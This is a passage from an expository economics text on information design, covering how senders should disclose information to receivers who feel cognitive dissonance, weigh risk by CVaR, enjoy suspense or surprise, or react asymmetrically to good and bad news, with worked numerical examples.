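Cognitive dissonance shows how much this can simplify the problem. Suppose the receiver's utility falls by ρ|ν − μ| when her belief moves from her prior μ to ν. This loss is linear on each side of μ, so the regions are the beliefs from 0 to μ and from μ to 1, with corners at 0, μ and 1. The sender should therefore either leave her belief alone or make her certain. Lipnowski and Mathevet give the example of a politician who campaigned on a firm belief and would look like a flip-flopper if she announced a new one, so she should seek either all the evidence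 or none.

If the politician otherwise wants to minimise squared error, as in the guessing example, then on average learning the truth reduces her error by μ(1 − μ) and adds 2ρμ(1 − μ) of dissonance. She should therefore want the truth if ρ is below 0.5 and avoid it if ρ is above 0.5, whatever her prior.

Temptation can instead make partial disclosure best. Suppose a client can invest her money or spend it on a holiday. Investing is worth 0.5 to her sensible side whatever the weather at the resort, but she suffers from temptation if she passes up a holiday that is probably sunny. The chance of rain is 0.4. If her adviser says nothing, she invests, but resisting the holiday lowers her utility by 0.2, to 0.3. If he tells her the weather, she takes the holiday whenever it is sunny and gets 0.5 only when it rains, for an average of 0.2. The adviser should tell her to take the holiday in a third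 of the sunny cases and to invest in all other cases. When he tells her to invest, she thinks rain and sun equally likely, feels no temptation and gets 0.5. That happens 80 percent of the time, so her average is 0.4.

The adviser's signal is structured like the prosecutor's, but he uses it to benefit the client. He would tell her everything about the asset's return, because only her sensible side cares about that information.

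### The doctor who gives false positives

Some people want to hear good news but not bad news. A doctor can't help such a patient by reporting only good results, because the patient would infer bad news from silence. Lipnowski and Mathevet model this patient with the guessing example, where ν is now her probability of being ill and k is between 0 and 1, but the strongest treatment available is some ā below 1. If she learns that she is almost certainly ill, she can't choose as strong a treatment as she would like, so the bad news is less useful and still unpleasant.

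The best policy uses only two recommendations, the strongest treatment and no treatment. The doctor recommends the strongest treatment to every ill patient and to just enough healthy ones that anyone who hears this recommendation puts her probability of illness at ā/√k or 1, whichever is smaller. When k is at most ā², the doctor tells everyone the truth.

Here is what this gives when ā is 0.6 and 30 patients in 100 are ill.

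| k | Tell nothing | Tell everything | Best policy | Healthy patients (of 70) who get a false positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.147 | −0.048 | −0.048 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.105 | −0.048 | −0.045 | 5 |
| 0.9 | −0.021 | −0.048 | −0.012 | 17 |

The false positives give an ill patient some reason to hope, since a few people who hear the same advice are healthy. The doctor doesn't deceive anyone, because patients know the policy. But at k = 0.5 the benefit over telling the truth is tiny, and some healthy patients get a treatment they don't need. The case for false positives depends on patients valuing doubt a great deal and on the doctor knowing this.

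The doctor should sometimes share information even when the prior is above ā and the patient is already receiving the strongest treatment. With k = 0.5 and a prior of 0.7, for example, the doctor should tell about 58 percent of the healthy patients that they are fine, because their relief outweighs the extra worry of everybody else.

### Senders with aims of their own

A sender pursuing its own payoff can exploit the failure of merging. The receiver with a prior of 0.6 preferred action 1 unless she was fairly certain of the state. A sender who wants action 0 can get it every time by moving her belief to 0.1 or 0.9, although she would have taken action 1 if left alone. This is impossible with an ordinary receiver, because if she took action 0 after every message, she would also take it at the prior. That is why the prosecutor could not get everybody convicted.

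In *Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents*, Anunrojwong, Iyer and Lingenbrink (2022) study receivers whose utility may be nonlinear in their beliefs, such as a customer who minds the variance of a waiting time as well as its average. They call such receivers *risk-conscious*, and they define *full persuasion* and characterise when a sender can achieve it. If the sender wants the same action in every state, full persuasion means that the receiver always takes that action. This is possible exactly when the prior is an average of beliefs at which she takes it, even if she wouldn't take it at the prior itself.

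Suppose the wait for a service is 0, 20 or 30 minutes, each equally likely. A customer joins the queue if the average wait plus a tenth of the variance of the wait is at most 28. The firm wants everyone to join.

| What the firm tells customers | What they conclude | Share who join |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Average 16.7, variance 155.6, total 32.2 | None |
| The exact wait | Totals of 0, 20 or 30 | Two thirds |
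| Whether there is any wait | Total of 0, or 27.5 for "20 or 30" | All |

The firm hides whether a wait will be 20 or 30 minutes, which keeps the customers it would lose by telling them. It does tell customers when there is no wait, and this removes most of the variance that would otherwise put everyone off.

For problems with two actions, in which the sender always prefers the same one, Anunrojwong and colleagues show that a linear program finds the best signal if the receiver's utility satisfies a convexity assumption. Each message then either reveals the state or leaves the receiver unsure between two states, as in the queue. If a message left the receiver unsure among three or more states, the sender could always split it into more informative messages that still lead to the same action.

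The customer likes information for its own sake, because the variance of a mixture of beliefs is at least the average variance of those beliefs. If she gets zero from joining at a total of 28, and one point for each point the total is below that, she gets an average of 0 when told nothing, 9.7 under the firm's policy and 12 when told everything.

The policy is also sensitive to small changes in the customer's limit. A customer whose limit was 27 instead of 28 would leave whenever she heard "20 or 30", so the firm would keep only a third of such customers, while telling them the exact wait would keep two thirds. A signal that is optimal for one receiver can therefore leave the firm worse off than full disclosure when the receiver is slightly different.

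### Receivers who judge options by their worst outcomes

*Conditional Value-at-Risk* (CVaR) is a standard risk measure in finance and engineering. A receiver who uses it values an option by its average payoff over the worst fraction r of outcomes. With r = 0.5, she considers only the worse half. *Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver* (Chen, 2026) works out how to persuade such a receiver.

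An agent evaluates a project by its CVaR, here the average payoff over the worst half of outcomes. The project pays 0, 1 or 5, depending on the state, and a safe alternative pays 0.9. If she learns that the project will pay 1, its CVaR is 1 and she accepts. If she learns instead that it will pay 0 with probability 0.4 or 5 with probability 0.6, the worst half consists of 0.4 of probability at 0 and 0.1 at 5, so the CVaR is again 1 and she accepts. If the two messages are merged with equal weight on each, the project pays 0, 1 or 5 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Its CVaR is then 0.6, and she refuses.

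The merger fails because it changes which outcomes count as the worst half. Chen fixes this by tracking which outcomes those are. For each action, the receiver's CVaR is the largest of several linear functions of her belief, and there are at most as many of these functions as states. In the project example, with p₀ and p₁ the probabilities of payoffs 0 and 1, the functions are 0, 1 − 2p₀ and 5 − 10p₀ − 8p₁. The second is the largest when she knows the project will pay 1, and the third is the largest when she faces the gamble between 0 and 5.

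Two messages can safely be merged if they lead to the same action and the same linear function is largest after both. The sender therefore needs at most one message for each pair of an action and a linear function, and can find the best signal exactly with a linear program. With m states and n actions, there are at most nm such pairs. The program has one variable for each pair in each state, so 10 states and 3 actions require at most 300 variables. The time needed to solve it grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

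The same method works for any attitude to risk that is the maximum of an explicit list of linear functions. It needs the list because a short rule can describe exponentially many functions. Chen proves that when the functions are given only by such a rule, deciding whether the sender can reach a given payoff is NP-hard, even with two actions and equally likely states. The proof encodes the clique problem, which is to find a group of points in a network that are all linked to each other, in the receiver's attitude to risk.

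Chen also gives an approximate method for cases in which the receiver's valuation depends smoothly on a limited number of averages under her posterior. She would gain very little by disobeying the resulting recommendations. If every recommended action beats its alternatives by a clear margin, which was not true of the firm's queue policy, she has no reason to disobey.

### Changing how cautious the receiver is

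In all these models, the receiver's attitude to risk stays fixed while her beliefs change. Liu (2026), in *Bayesian Risk Preference Persuasion*, lets a sender influence the attitude too. The receiver starts with a measure of risk such as CVaR and gets a message from the sender about which state she is in. When she later observes the state, she revises how she measures the remaining risk. Liu requires this revision to be time-consistent, so that her evaluations before and after she learns the state are consistent with each other.

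Suppose the receiver cares about the worst 10 percent of losses overall. Losses are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in a bad state and from 0 to 80 in a good one. If she thinks the bad state has probability 0.2, the worst 10 percent are the losses above 75. These make up a quarter of the losses possible in the bad state, so to be consistent she must look at the worst 25 percent in that state, which average 87.5. If a message raises her probability of the bad state to 0.5, the worst 10 percent are the losses above 80. In the bad state she then looks at the worst 20 percent, which average 90.

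She knows she is in the same bad state in both cases, but she evaluates it more cautiously in the second because of what she believed earlier. A sender who chooses the earlier message can therefore influence how she treats a risk after the message no longer gives her any information. Liu considers both a sender who only wants to shift the receiver's attitude and one who cares about the decision that follows.

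Liu's main application is reinsurance, in which one insurer pays another to take on part of its risk. The reinsurer, as sender, designs information about the state. This lowers its expected losses for some parameter values but gains it nothing for others. Liu computes the best signals for the cases where it helps.

It is debatable whether the receiver's preferences have really changed. She still cares about the worst 10 percent overall, and her later caution follows from this concern and her earlier belief. The sender would have no such influence over an agent that judged each state afresh, by the worst 10 percent of losses within it, but that agent's judgements before and after learning the state might conflict.

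## Agents who enjoy suspense or surprise

The patients and customers in the models so far cared which beliefs they held when they acted. Someone watching a football match on television has no decision to make, and she will learn the result at the final whistle either way. She still prefers a match that stays in doubt to one that is effectively decided after ten minutes, because she enjoys how her beliefs change during the match.

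*Suspense and Surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, 2015) builds a theory of entertainment on a preference for suspense or surprise. The sender might be a novelist, a casino or the body that sets a sport's rules. It chooses how to disclose information over a fixed number of periods to give a Bayesian receiver the most suspense, or the most surprise.

### Measuring the two feelings

Both measures start from the change in the receiver's probability of each state. Write μₜ for the probability of a state after period t. Square the change, add up the squares over all the states, and apply a function u:

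Suspense in period t = u(E[Σ(μₜ₊₁ − μₜ)²])

Surprise in period t = u(Σ(μₜ − μₜ₋₁)²)

E is the average over the messages the receiver might get next. The function u is increasing and strictly concave, with u(0) = 0, and most of the examples use the square root. The receiver's utility is the sum over periods.

*Suspense* depends on what might happen next, while *surprise* depends on what has just happened. Suppose a rugby match depends on one last kick, and the kicker succeeds three times in four. Viewers feel the same suspense before the kick whether or not it goes over. A successful kick raises their probability that the kicker's team wins from 0.75 to 1, while a miss lowers it to 0, which is a much greater surprise.

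Ely and colleagues defend the concavity of u by comparing two mystery novels. One gives out clues steadily. The other gives none for the first third, names the murderer in a single chapter, and then reveals nothing more. If u were linear, the two novels would be equally suspenseful. A concave u makes the steady one more suspenseful, as most readers would expect.

### The sender has a fixed amount of movement to spend

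If a state has probability μ now and μ′ after the next message, the expected squared change in its probability is E[μ′²] − μ², because μ′ averages to μ. This equals μ(1 − μ) − E[μ′(1 − μ′)].

The quantity μ(1 − μ) measures uncertainty about the state, and is zero when the receiver is certain and largest at μ = 0.5. The expected squared movement of a belief in any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty during that period. When we add up the periods, the uncertainty at the end of each one cancels against the uncertainty at the start of the next, leaving only the first and last terms. If the schedule ends in full disclosure, the last term is zero, and the expected total squared movement is the sum of μ(1 − μ) over the states, evaluated at the prior.

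For a ticket with an even chance of winning, winning and losing each contribute 0.25 of variance, so the total is 0.5 under every schedule that reveals the result by the end. Ely and colleagues call this a "budget of variance". A sender who reveals more today has less to reveal tomorrow. Never revealing the result leaves part of the budget unused, so the most suspenseful schedule must end in full disclosure.

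A receiver whose beliefs move by more than this total, on average over many tickets, isn't updating by Bayes' rule. Ely and colleagues credit Augenblick and Rabin with building a test of rationality on this property.

### Why an even division is best

The sender can choose only how to divide the total among periods. The example below compares different divisions over two periods, using the square-root function.

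| Schedule for the even-chance ticket | Expected movement in period 1 | Expected movement in period 2 | Total suspense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement at once | 0.5 | 0 | 0.707 |
| Announcement at the end | 0 | 0.5 | 0.707 |
| Hint that leads to 0.25 or 0.75, then the result | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.966 |
| Hint that leads to 0.146 or 0.854, then the result | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

Each extra unit of movement in a period adds less suspense than the one before, so the sender should shift movement from the period with more to the period with less until the two are equal. The first hint must then resolve half the uncertainty, which it does by moving the probability of winning to 0.146 or 0.854.

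This receiver doesn't care whether a single announcement comes early or late, but strictly prefers to hear the news in two steps. The Kreps–Porteus model rules out this combination of preferences.

Ely and colleagues give the example of a television host who must reveal which of two contestants is going home. She first calls one of them forward, then announces that person's fate. If she always calls the loser, viewers learn the result from the first call, but if she tosses a coin to decide whom to call, they learn nothing from it. By the arithmetic in the table, she should call the loser about 85 percent of the time, as long as viewers know she does this. Calling the loser 15 percent of the time would work just as well.

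At even odds, a single announcement produces the least suspense of any schedule that ends in full disclosure. Since u is concave and starts at zero, a period that uses a given fraction of the total of 0.5 produces at least that fraction of the suspense from using it all at once. The fractions add up to one, so splitting the total across periods never produces less suspense than a single announcement.

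Ely and colleagues state this for all priors, but with the square-root function it fails when a win is unlikely. Suppose the chance of winning is 0.1. A single announcement gives suspense of 0.424. Alternatively, a message in period 1 either rules out a win, with probability 2/3, or raises the chance of one to 0.3, and the result follows in period 2. Suspense is then 0.2 in the first period. In the second it is 0.648 if a win is still possible, which happens a third of the time, and zero otherwise. The average total is 0.416, slightly less than with the single announcement. An even division between the two periods is still best, and gives 0.6. It moves the chance of winning to 0.047 or 0.953 in the first period, so the receiver never learns the result early.

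### Reversals that grow rarer and larger

The same reasoning gives the best path over any number of periods. With ten periods and the even-chance ticket, uncertainty must fall by 0.05 in each period, whatever the messages turn out to be. So after any given period, the probability of winning must be at one of two points, equally far above and below 0.5. Over time, the probability moves between an upper track that climbs towards 1 and a lower track that falls towards 0.

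In each period, the receiver gets either a small confirmation of its current belief or a reversal that moves it to the other track. The figures below are for a receiver on the upper track.

| Period | Probability of winning before the message | After a confirmation | After a reversal | Chance of a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.658 | 0.724 | 0.276 | 14.6% |
| 5 | 0.816 | 0.854 | 0.146 | 5.3% |
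| 10 | 0.974 | 1 | 0 | 2.6% |

Reversals become rarer as the end approaches, and each one changes the receiver's belief more. They have to become rarer because a receiver who is 97 percent sure of winning must be right 97 percent of the time. They can still keep up the suspense because it depends on the squared change in belief, which gives large changes more weight.

In 58 percent of cases, the first hint points to the right answer and no reversal follows. The receiver feels just as much suspense in these cases as in the others, because suspense comes from the reversals that could have happened. A receiver that is hurt more by bad news than it is pleased by good news would feel differently about this schedule, because a late reversal can turn strong hope into disappointment.

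Ely and colleagues point out that most sports can't follow this pattern. In football, a team that is behind can equalise, which raises the uncertainty again. They suggest coming closer to the ideal by having the last team to score win and making scoring harder as the match goes on, for instance by shrinking the goal.

The same schedule is best for every strictly concave u, so the sender doesn't need to know much about the receiver to use it. The numbers change if we define suspense by the expected fall in entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty in information theory. The sender should then divide the prior's entropy evenly across periods, and in the two-period case the best hint moves the belief to 0.11 or 0.89 instead of 0.146 or 0.854. If the receiver feels more involved in some periods than others, as readers do once they know the characters, the sender should put more of the movement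 in those periods.

With the square-root function, total suspense in the model is proportional to the square root of the number of periods, so a sender could double it just by cutting each period into four. Ely and colleagues suggest dividing the total by that square root, or subtracting a penalty for the receiver's time, since a novel can be too long. Neither correction changes how schedules with the same number of periods compare.

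### Stories with more than two endings

The suspense-optimal path is unique when there are two states, but with three or more the sender has some freedom in choosing the path, because many different beliefs leave the same amount of uncertainty.

Suppose a novel has three equally likely suspects and four chapters. The initial uncertainty is 2/3, so each chapter should reduce it by 1/6. The first chapter could raise one suspect's probability to 2/3 and lower the others to 1/6 each, or it could clear one suspect and leave the other two equally likely. Both leave uncertainty of 1/2, so both fit the best schedule. Ely and colleagues call the first approach *alive till the end* and the second *sequential elimination*. The second resembles a knockout tournament, or a mystery in which the suspects are killed one by one.

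Readers may care about some suspects more than others. If they mainly want to know whether the heroine did it, the sender should give her probability more weight. When the sender can choose both how much readers care about each character and the initial odds, the best choice gives every character who matters a prior probability of guilt of one half. Either two characters matter and are equally likely to be guilty, or only one matters and readers don't care which of the others did it if that character is innocent.

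### The best schedule for surprise

Maximising surprise is harder, and Ely and colleagues solve the problem exactly only for two states, the square-root function and up to three periods. With two states and that function, surprise is proportional to the size of the change in the receiver's probability of winning, so total surprise is proportional to the sum of those sizes.

Suppose there are two periods and the probability starts at 0.5. If the first message moves it by d in either direction, the expected movement in the second period, when the result comes out, is 0.5 − 2d². Total expected movement is 0.5 + d − 2d², which is largest at d = 0.25. The first message then moves the probability to 0.25 or 0.75, and the total is 0.625. The most suspenseful schedule, whose first message moves the probability to 0.146 or 0.854, gives 0.604, and a single announcement gives 0.5.

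With three periods, the first message again moves the receiver's belief to 0.25 or 0.75. The second moves it either back to 0.5 or to certainty, with equal chances. If the belief is back at 0.5, the third message reveals the answer. The belief moves by 0.5 in total if the receiver learns the answer in the second period and by 1 if it learns in the third, so the average is 0.75.

A sender maximising suspense would never risk revealing the result early. A sender maximising surprise accepts that risk for the chance that the belief returns to 0.5, where a large final movement is possible. Uncertainty can therefore rise as well as fall before the surprise-maximising sender reveals the result.

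The surprise-optimal and suspense-optimal paths differ more as the number of periods grows. When many periods remain, each message on a surprise-optimal path moves beliefs only slightly, but the movements go back and forth and add up. At even odds, expected total movement grows in proportion to the square root of the number of periods and is about 4 with 100 periods. On the suspense-optimal path, it never exceeds 1, however many periods there are. Ely and colleagues compare the surprise-optimal pattern to basketball, in which every basket shifts the odds a little, and the suspense-optimal pattern to football, in which most minutes change almost nothing but any of them might bring a goal.

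A sender who doesn't know whether its receiver prefers suspense or surprise does better with the surprise-optimal schedule. Ely and colleagues calculated the possible combinations of the two for ten periods and found that this schedule produces only a little less suspense than the suspense-optimal one, which produces little surprise. But the surprise-optimal schedule is more sensitive to the receiver's exact preferences. If u is concave enough, for example, it may be best never to reveal the whole truth.

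### The temptation to add a twist

In the three-period example, just before the second message, the story might be about to end early with a total movement of 0.5. The sender would rather send the message that returns the receiver's belief to 0.5, because the total will then be 1. If nothing prevents it, the sender will do this every time.

A receiver who expects the second message to always cancel the first will stop reacting to the first. In a murder mystery, readers who know that the author always clears the obvious suspect in the last chapter learn nothing from the bloody glove in chapter two. A clue can make the butler 90 percent likely to be guilty only if he is guilty in nine out of ten such books.

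Ely and colleagues show that a sender that can't commit must be equally willing to follow every path of beliefs that occurs, so all the paths must produce the same surprise. On one of them, beliefs move to the answer without reversing, and at even odds, that movement totals 0.5. The sender therefore gets 0.5 on average, the same as from a single announcement, instead of the 0.75 it could get with commitment.

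The prosecutor also needed commitment, because he was tempted to report guilt whatever the evidence. A sender maximising surprise wants to entertain the receiver, and it would be tempted to depart from its schedule even if it were entirely benevolent. A sender maximising suspense doesn't face this problem, because every path on its best schedule gives the receiver the same suspense, so it gains nothing by favouring one path over another.

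Sport solves the problem without any promise, because the players want to win. A team that is far ahead won't let its opponents back into the match to please the crowd. An editor who later chooses which matches to show can undo this. If a channel of classic matches shows only comebacks, its viewers will expect one and won't be surprised by it. A fan who asks a friend which recorded matches are worth watching has the same problem. Ely and colleagues suspect that competition between entertainers makes things worse, since each wants to drop the dull endings that make the other endings surprising.

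### When the sender controls only the rules

Few senders can choose a belief path directly. A sports league, for example, can choose the number of games in a play-off or the order of events, and the receiver's beliefs then follow from the results.

A longer play-off reveals the winner more slowly, which adds suspense and surprise, but it also makes the better team more likely to win, which reduces uncertainty. If one team wins 60 percent of games, a best-of-seven series produces about 1.9 times as much suspense as a single game, and the best length is 23 games. The best length falls to five games if the team wins 70 percent of games, and to a single game if it wins 80 percent. Suspense and surprise are proportional here, so the same length maximises both.

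Ely and colleagues prove that the order of events doesn't affect expected suspense or expected surprise in one large class of contests. In these contests, two candidates compete in a series of independent votes, each worth some number of delegates, and one of them needs a fixed number to win. Each vote contributes to both in proportion to the chance that the others leave it decisive, and that chance doesn't depend on when the vote takes place. An organiser who puts the big votes last to build excitement gains nothing on average, because the race may already be over by then.

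### Agents who enjoy being hard to predict

Most viewers also want one side to win. In the model of Ely and colleagues, this preference doesn't change the best schedule for revealing information at given odds, but it does change which odds the viewer would choose. *Randomization, Surprise, and Adversarial Forecasters* (Corrao, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2026) studies agents who care about both surprise and the outcome.

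In this model, an imaginary opponent called the *adversarial forecaster* knows the odds and makes the forecast with the smallest expected error. That expected error measures unpredictability and is the agent's suspense. The agent's total utility is ordinary expected utility plus suspense. An outcome that is certain gives no suspense because the forecaster can predict it without error.

Suppose a fan gets 1 if her team wins and −1 if it loses, plus the forecaster's error, which is γ times the squared distance between its forecast and the result. If the team wins with probability p, the best forecast is 2p − 1 and the expected error is 4γp(1 − p), so the fan's expected utility is 2p − 1 + 4γp(1 − p). If γ is at most 0.5, she prefers a certain win. If γ is 1, she is happiest when her team has a 75 percent chance of winning, which gives her a utility of 1.25. A certain win and an evenly matched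 game each give her 1.

These preferences depart from expected utility only mildly. Corrao and colleagues prove that the model covers exactly the agents who meet two conditions. First, they rank similar gambles almost as an expected-utility maximiser would, and this approximation changes smoothly from gamble to gamble. Second, they never dislike mixing two gambles they like equally. Many of these agents strictly prefer the mixture, so they may toss a coin between two options to make the result harder to predict.

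### Wanting to know early or late

Corrao and colleagues apply the model to a receiver who may get some news in period 1 and learns the result in period 2. The receiver puts weight β on the suspense before the final result and 1 − β on the suspense before the early news.

If β is close to 1, the best schedule reveals nothing in period 1, because early news would reduce uncertainty that the receiver would rather keep. If β is close to 0, the best schedule reveals everything in period 1. For values of β in between, the best schedule may reveal part of the answer early, and it never needs to lead the receiver to more than three different beliefs.

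Let s and S be the shallowest and steepest slopes, over the possible range, of the function that turns movement into utility. Full early disclosure is best whenever β is at most s/(2(s + S)), and silence until the end is best whenever β is at least 1 − s/(2(s + S)). If the steepest slope is twice the shallowest, the thresholds are 1/6 and 5/6. These bounds are cautious. For a straight line, they are 1/4 and 3/4, but the receiver switches at exactly 1/2.

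The square-root function is infinitely steep at zero, so these thresholds don't apply to it. A receiver with that function wants some of the movement in each period unless one of the weights is zero.

| Weight on late suspense (β) | Best early news at even odds |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Leads to 0.015 or 0.985 |
| 0.5 | Leads to 0.146 or 0.854 |
| 0.8 | Leads to 0.379 or 0.621 |

With equal weights, the best schedule is the two-period one that Ely and colleagues found. Here, unlike in the Kreps–Porteus model, whether the receiver prefers to learn early or late depends on when they most enjoy waiting. A sender who misjudged the weights would disclose too much or too little of the answer in period 1.

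### Making mistakes on purpose

Suspense about the schedule does not harm a receiver that has no decision to make. In Corrao and colleagues' model, receivers can also enjoy suspense about their own payoffs, which can lead them to choose badly.

Suppose an agent must guess which of two equally likely states is true. It gets b if it guesses correctly and nothing otherwise, and learning the state doesn't reduce its payoff. An ordinary agent learns the state and always guesses correctly. An agent that values its average payoff plus γ times the variance of its payoff always guesses correctly only if γb is at most 1. If γb is greater than 1, it guesses correctly with probability 1/2 + 1/(2γb). With γ = 1 and b = 2, it guesses correctly three times in four. Its average payoff is then 1.5 and the variance is 0.75, for a total of 2.25, compared with 2 if it always guessed correctly.

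Raising the stakes b makes this agent less accurate, because the benefit of a correct guess grows in proportion to b while the variance grows with b². When information is also costly, accuracy first rises with the stakes and then falls, because at low stakes the agent doesn't think the state is worth learning, and at high stakes it makes its own success less predictable.

The agent may even want information that an ordinary agent would have no use for. In another example, one action's payoff is 1 higher than the other's in both states, and each action's payoff is 1 higher in the good state than in the bad one. An ordinary agent takes the better action whatever the state. An agent with γ above 1 learns the state if it can do so for free, then takes the better action in the good state and deliberately takes the worse one in the bad state. Its payoffs are then 0 or 2 instead of 1 or 2, so it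 gives up half a unit on average for the wider spread.

An observer who saw these agents guess wrong and make inferior choices might conclude that they lacked information. But a sender who disclosed more would change nothing, because the agents already know the state when they choose.

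## Agents who react to good and bad news

The suspense and surprise models count a rise in the receiver's hopes the same as an equal fall, but most people feel the two differently. A candidate waiting to hear about a job is pleased when her chances improve and hurt when they worsen, long before she starts work or gives up. Economists call these feelings *news utility*. Kőszegi and Rabin first modeled it in 2009, and Duraj and He (2019), in *Dynamic Information Design with Diminishing Sensitivity Over News*, work out how a sender should disclose the truth to someone who has it.

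The receiver gets a prize in the last period and cannot affect it. If the utility she expects from the prize changes by x from one period to the next, she gets utility μ(x), where μ is an increasing function and μ(0) = 0. Her total utility is the sum of these μ(x) terms plus the utility of the prize. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

### Why loss aversion favours a single announcement

A receiver has *loss aversion* if bad news hurts her more than good news of the same size pleases her. The simplest version counts gains once and losses twice. If she holds the ticket with an even chance of a prize worth 1, a single announcement raises or lowers her expectations by 0.5. This gives her 0.5 or −1 with equal chances, for an average of −0.25, regardless of when the announcement comes.

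Suppose a hint moves her chance of winning to 0.25 or 0.75 before she hears the result. The hint gives her 0.25 if her chance rises and −0.5 if it falls, an average of −0.125. If her chance is then 0.75, the result gives her 0.25 with probability 0.75 and −1.5 with probability 0.25, an average of −0.1875. The average is the same if her chance is 0.25. Together, the two steps give her an average of −0.3125.

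The difference arises because Bayes plausibility makes the expected rises in her beliefs equal the expected falls in every period. When losses count twice, each unit of movement therefore lowers her utility by half a unit on average. Her beliefs move by 0.5 in total under a single announcement and by 0.625 on average under the two steps. A single jump from 0.5 to certainty involves the least movement, so a loss-averse receiver of this kind wants all the news at once. At even odds, the same schedule gives a receiver who enjoys suspense the lowest utility she can get from full disclosure.

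This disutility from news can exceed the value of the prize. The most surprising schedule over 100 periods moves beliefs by about 4 in total, which gives this receiver a disutility of 2. The ticket's expected prize is 0.5, so she would refuse it even if it were free. Duraj and He point out that a sufficiently loss-averse receiver may prefer no chance of a prize to a 1 percent chance if she would learn the result gradually. If losses count twice as much as gains, a single announcement about such a ticket gives her a disutility of 0.0099, slightly less than the 0.01 the ticket is worth. If an early message instead either rules out a win or raises the chance to 10 percent, the disutility is 0.018, and she is better off without the ticket.

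### When large pieces of news lose some of their force

Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 prospect theory included *diminishing sensitivity* as well as loss aversion. They noticed that people perceive changes in temperature or brightness less sharply as the changes get larger, and proposed that the same holds for money. In news utility, diminishing sensitivity means that each further unit of good or bad news in one period adds less feeling than the one before. Duraj and He observe that almost all later work on gains and losses kept loss aversion and dropped diminishing sensitivity.

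Suppose, for example, that good news of size x gives the receiver utility √x and bad news gives −λ√x, where λ is the weight on losses. Good news of size 0.5 then gives 0.707 if it comes all at once and 1 if it comes in two equal pieces. Bad news of size 0.5 gives −0.707λ all at once and −λ in two equal pieces. The receiver therefore prefers to hear good news in pieces and bad news all at once.

Some schedules come close to this. In one, the sender sends an early message that either rules out a win, with probability 1/3, or raises the chance of winning to 0.75. A winner then hears good news twice, and a loser hears bad news only once. In the reverse schedule, the early message either confirms a win, with probability 1/3, or lowers the chance to 0.25. The table gives average news utility for the even-chance ticket.

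| Schedule | Straight lines, λ = 2 | Square root, λ = 1 | Square root, λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single announcement | −0.25 | 0 | −0.177 |
| Two steps (0.25 or 0.75) | −0.3125 | 0 | −0.273 |
| Good news in pieces | −0.292 | 0.203 | 0.013 |
| Bad news in pieces | −0.292 | −0.203 | −0.495 |

If utility from news is linear in gains and in losses, it doesn't matter whether the good news or the bad news comes in pieces, and every extra step lowers utility. If it instead grows with the square root of the gain or loss, a single announcement ranks between good news in pieces and bad news in pieces. *Dynamic information preference and communication with diminishing sensitivity over news* (Duraj and He, 2024) has this ranking as its main result. Agents prefer good news in pieces to a single announcement if loss aversion is weak enough, and they prefer a single announcement to bad news in pieces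 at any level of loss aversion. Experiments on whether people prefer good news in pieces or bad news in pieces have given mixed results.

### Waiting for a job offer and waiting out a quarantine

Ann has interviewed for her dream job. A rejection would come by email on Friday, but an offer could come on any weekday, so every day without an email is bad news. She sets up a filter that holds the firm's emails until 5 p.m. on Friday. Bob, who phones a relative abroad once a week, learns that she is in quarantine after possible exposure to a dangerous virus. If she is infected, she will fall ill within a week, so every day she stays well is good news. Bob starts to phone her daily.

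Duraj and He use these two cases to show how the same kind of person can want opposite schedules. Suppose that both waits last five days, that the odds are even, and that the decisive event, if it comes, is equally likely on each day. If no offer comes, Ann's chance of getting one falls from 0.5 to 0.444, 0.375, 0.286, 0.167 and 0. If Bob's relative stays well, the chance that she is healthy rises from 0.5 to 0.556, 0.625, 0.714, 0.833 and 1.

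With the square root and a loss weight of 1.5, Ann's average news utility is −1.16 if she reads her email as it arrives and −0.18 if she uses the filter. Bob gets 0.44 from daily calls and −0.18 from a single call at the end. He would keep phoning daily unless bad news weighed nearly 15 times as much as good news.

The same person may prefer to follow events as they happen or to learn only the outcome, depending on which outcome she wants. Suppose a political candidate loses a televised debate as soon as she makes a gaffe, and wins if she makes none. Each minute without a gaffe is slightly good news for her supporters and slightly bad news for her opponents. Opponents should skip the debate and read the result the next morning, however loss-averse they are. Supporters should watch it live, unless they are too loss-averse. Duraj and He suggest that this could divide the news market, with some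 outlets reporting every small event and others only the outcome.

The models in earlier sections can't produce this reversal. Duraj and He show that a viewer makes the same choice whichever candidate she prefers if she enjoys suspense or surprise, has straight-line news utility, or has utility that is a concave function of her current hopes. Likewise, a Kreps–Porteus agent holding one of three closed boxes had to make the same choice whether one box or two held a prize. With one prize, a receiver with square-root news utility would open the other boxes one at a time, because she would then get mild encouragement or one decisive piece of bad news. With two prizes, she would open her own box first.

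Duraj and He also apply the idea to game shows. Suppose a contestant has an even chance of winning a large prize in a five-round game. In one format, she must win all five rounds, each with an 87 percent chance. In the other, she needs to win only one round, each with a 13 percent chance. The two formats give the same suspense and the same surprise, but an audience that wants her to win gets good news a little at a time in the first format and bad news a little at a time in the second. Duraj and He say that the vast majority of game shows resemble the first, though they give no count.

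### Why bad news in pieces is always worse

The proof in Duraj and He compares the schedules separately for losers and winners. A loser's expectations fall by the same total under any schedule that gives her only bad news. Under diminishing sensitivity, several small falls hurt more than one large fall, so she is worse off when the bad news comes in pieces.

Suppose a winner first hears bad news, which lowers her chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.25, and then good news, which raises it to 1. The rise of 0.75 gives her less utility than separate rises of 0.25 and 0.5 would give in total. The fall of 0.25 takes away at least as much utility as a rise of 0.25 would give. She therefore gets less utility overall than if her chance had risen directly from 0.5 to 1.

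The argument covers every path, so a receiver who hears bad news in pieces never ends up better off than she would have with one announcement. Ann loses nothing by using her filter if the offer comes on Monday, and she gains from using it if the offer comes on any other day.

Reversing the same steps shows that giving good news in pieces is better when the receiver isn't loss-averse. Loss aversion weakens this argument because some receivers who end up losing get false hope first. Their expectations rise and then fall further than they would have without it, and the extra fall counts for more than the rise.

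### When a single announcement is not the best schedule

Consider a schedule that differs only slightly from a single announcement. An early message either rules out a win or makes the receiver almost certain of one, say 99 percent sure, and the result follows in the last period. If v is her initial chance of winning, Duraj and He show that some schedule of this kind beats a single announcement if

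μ(1 − v) − μ(−v) + μ′(0⁺) − μ′(1 − v) + μ(−1) > 0.

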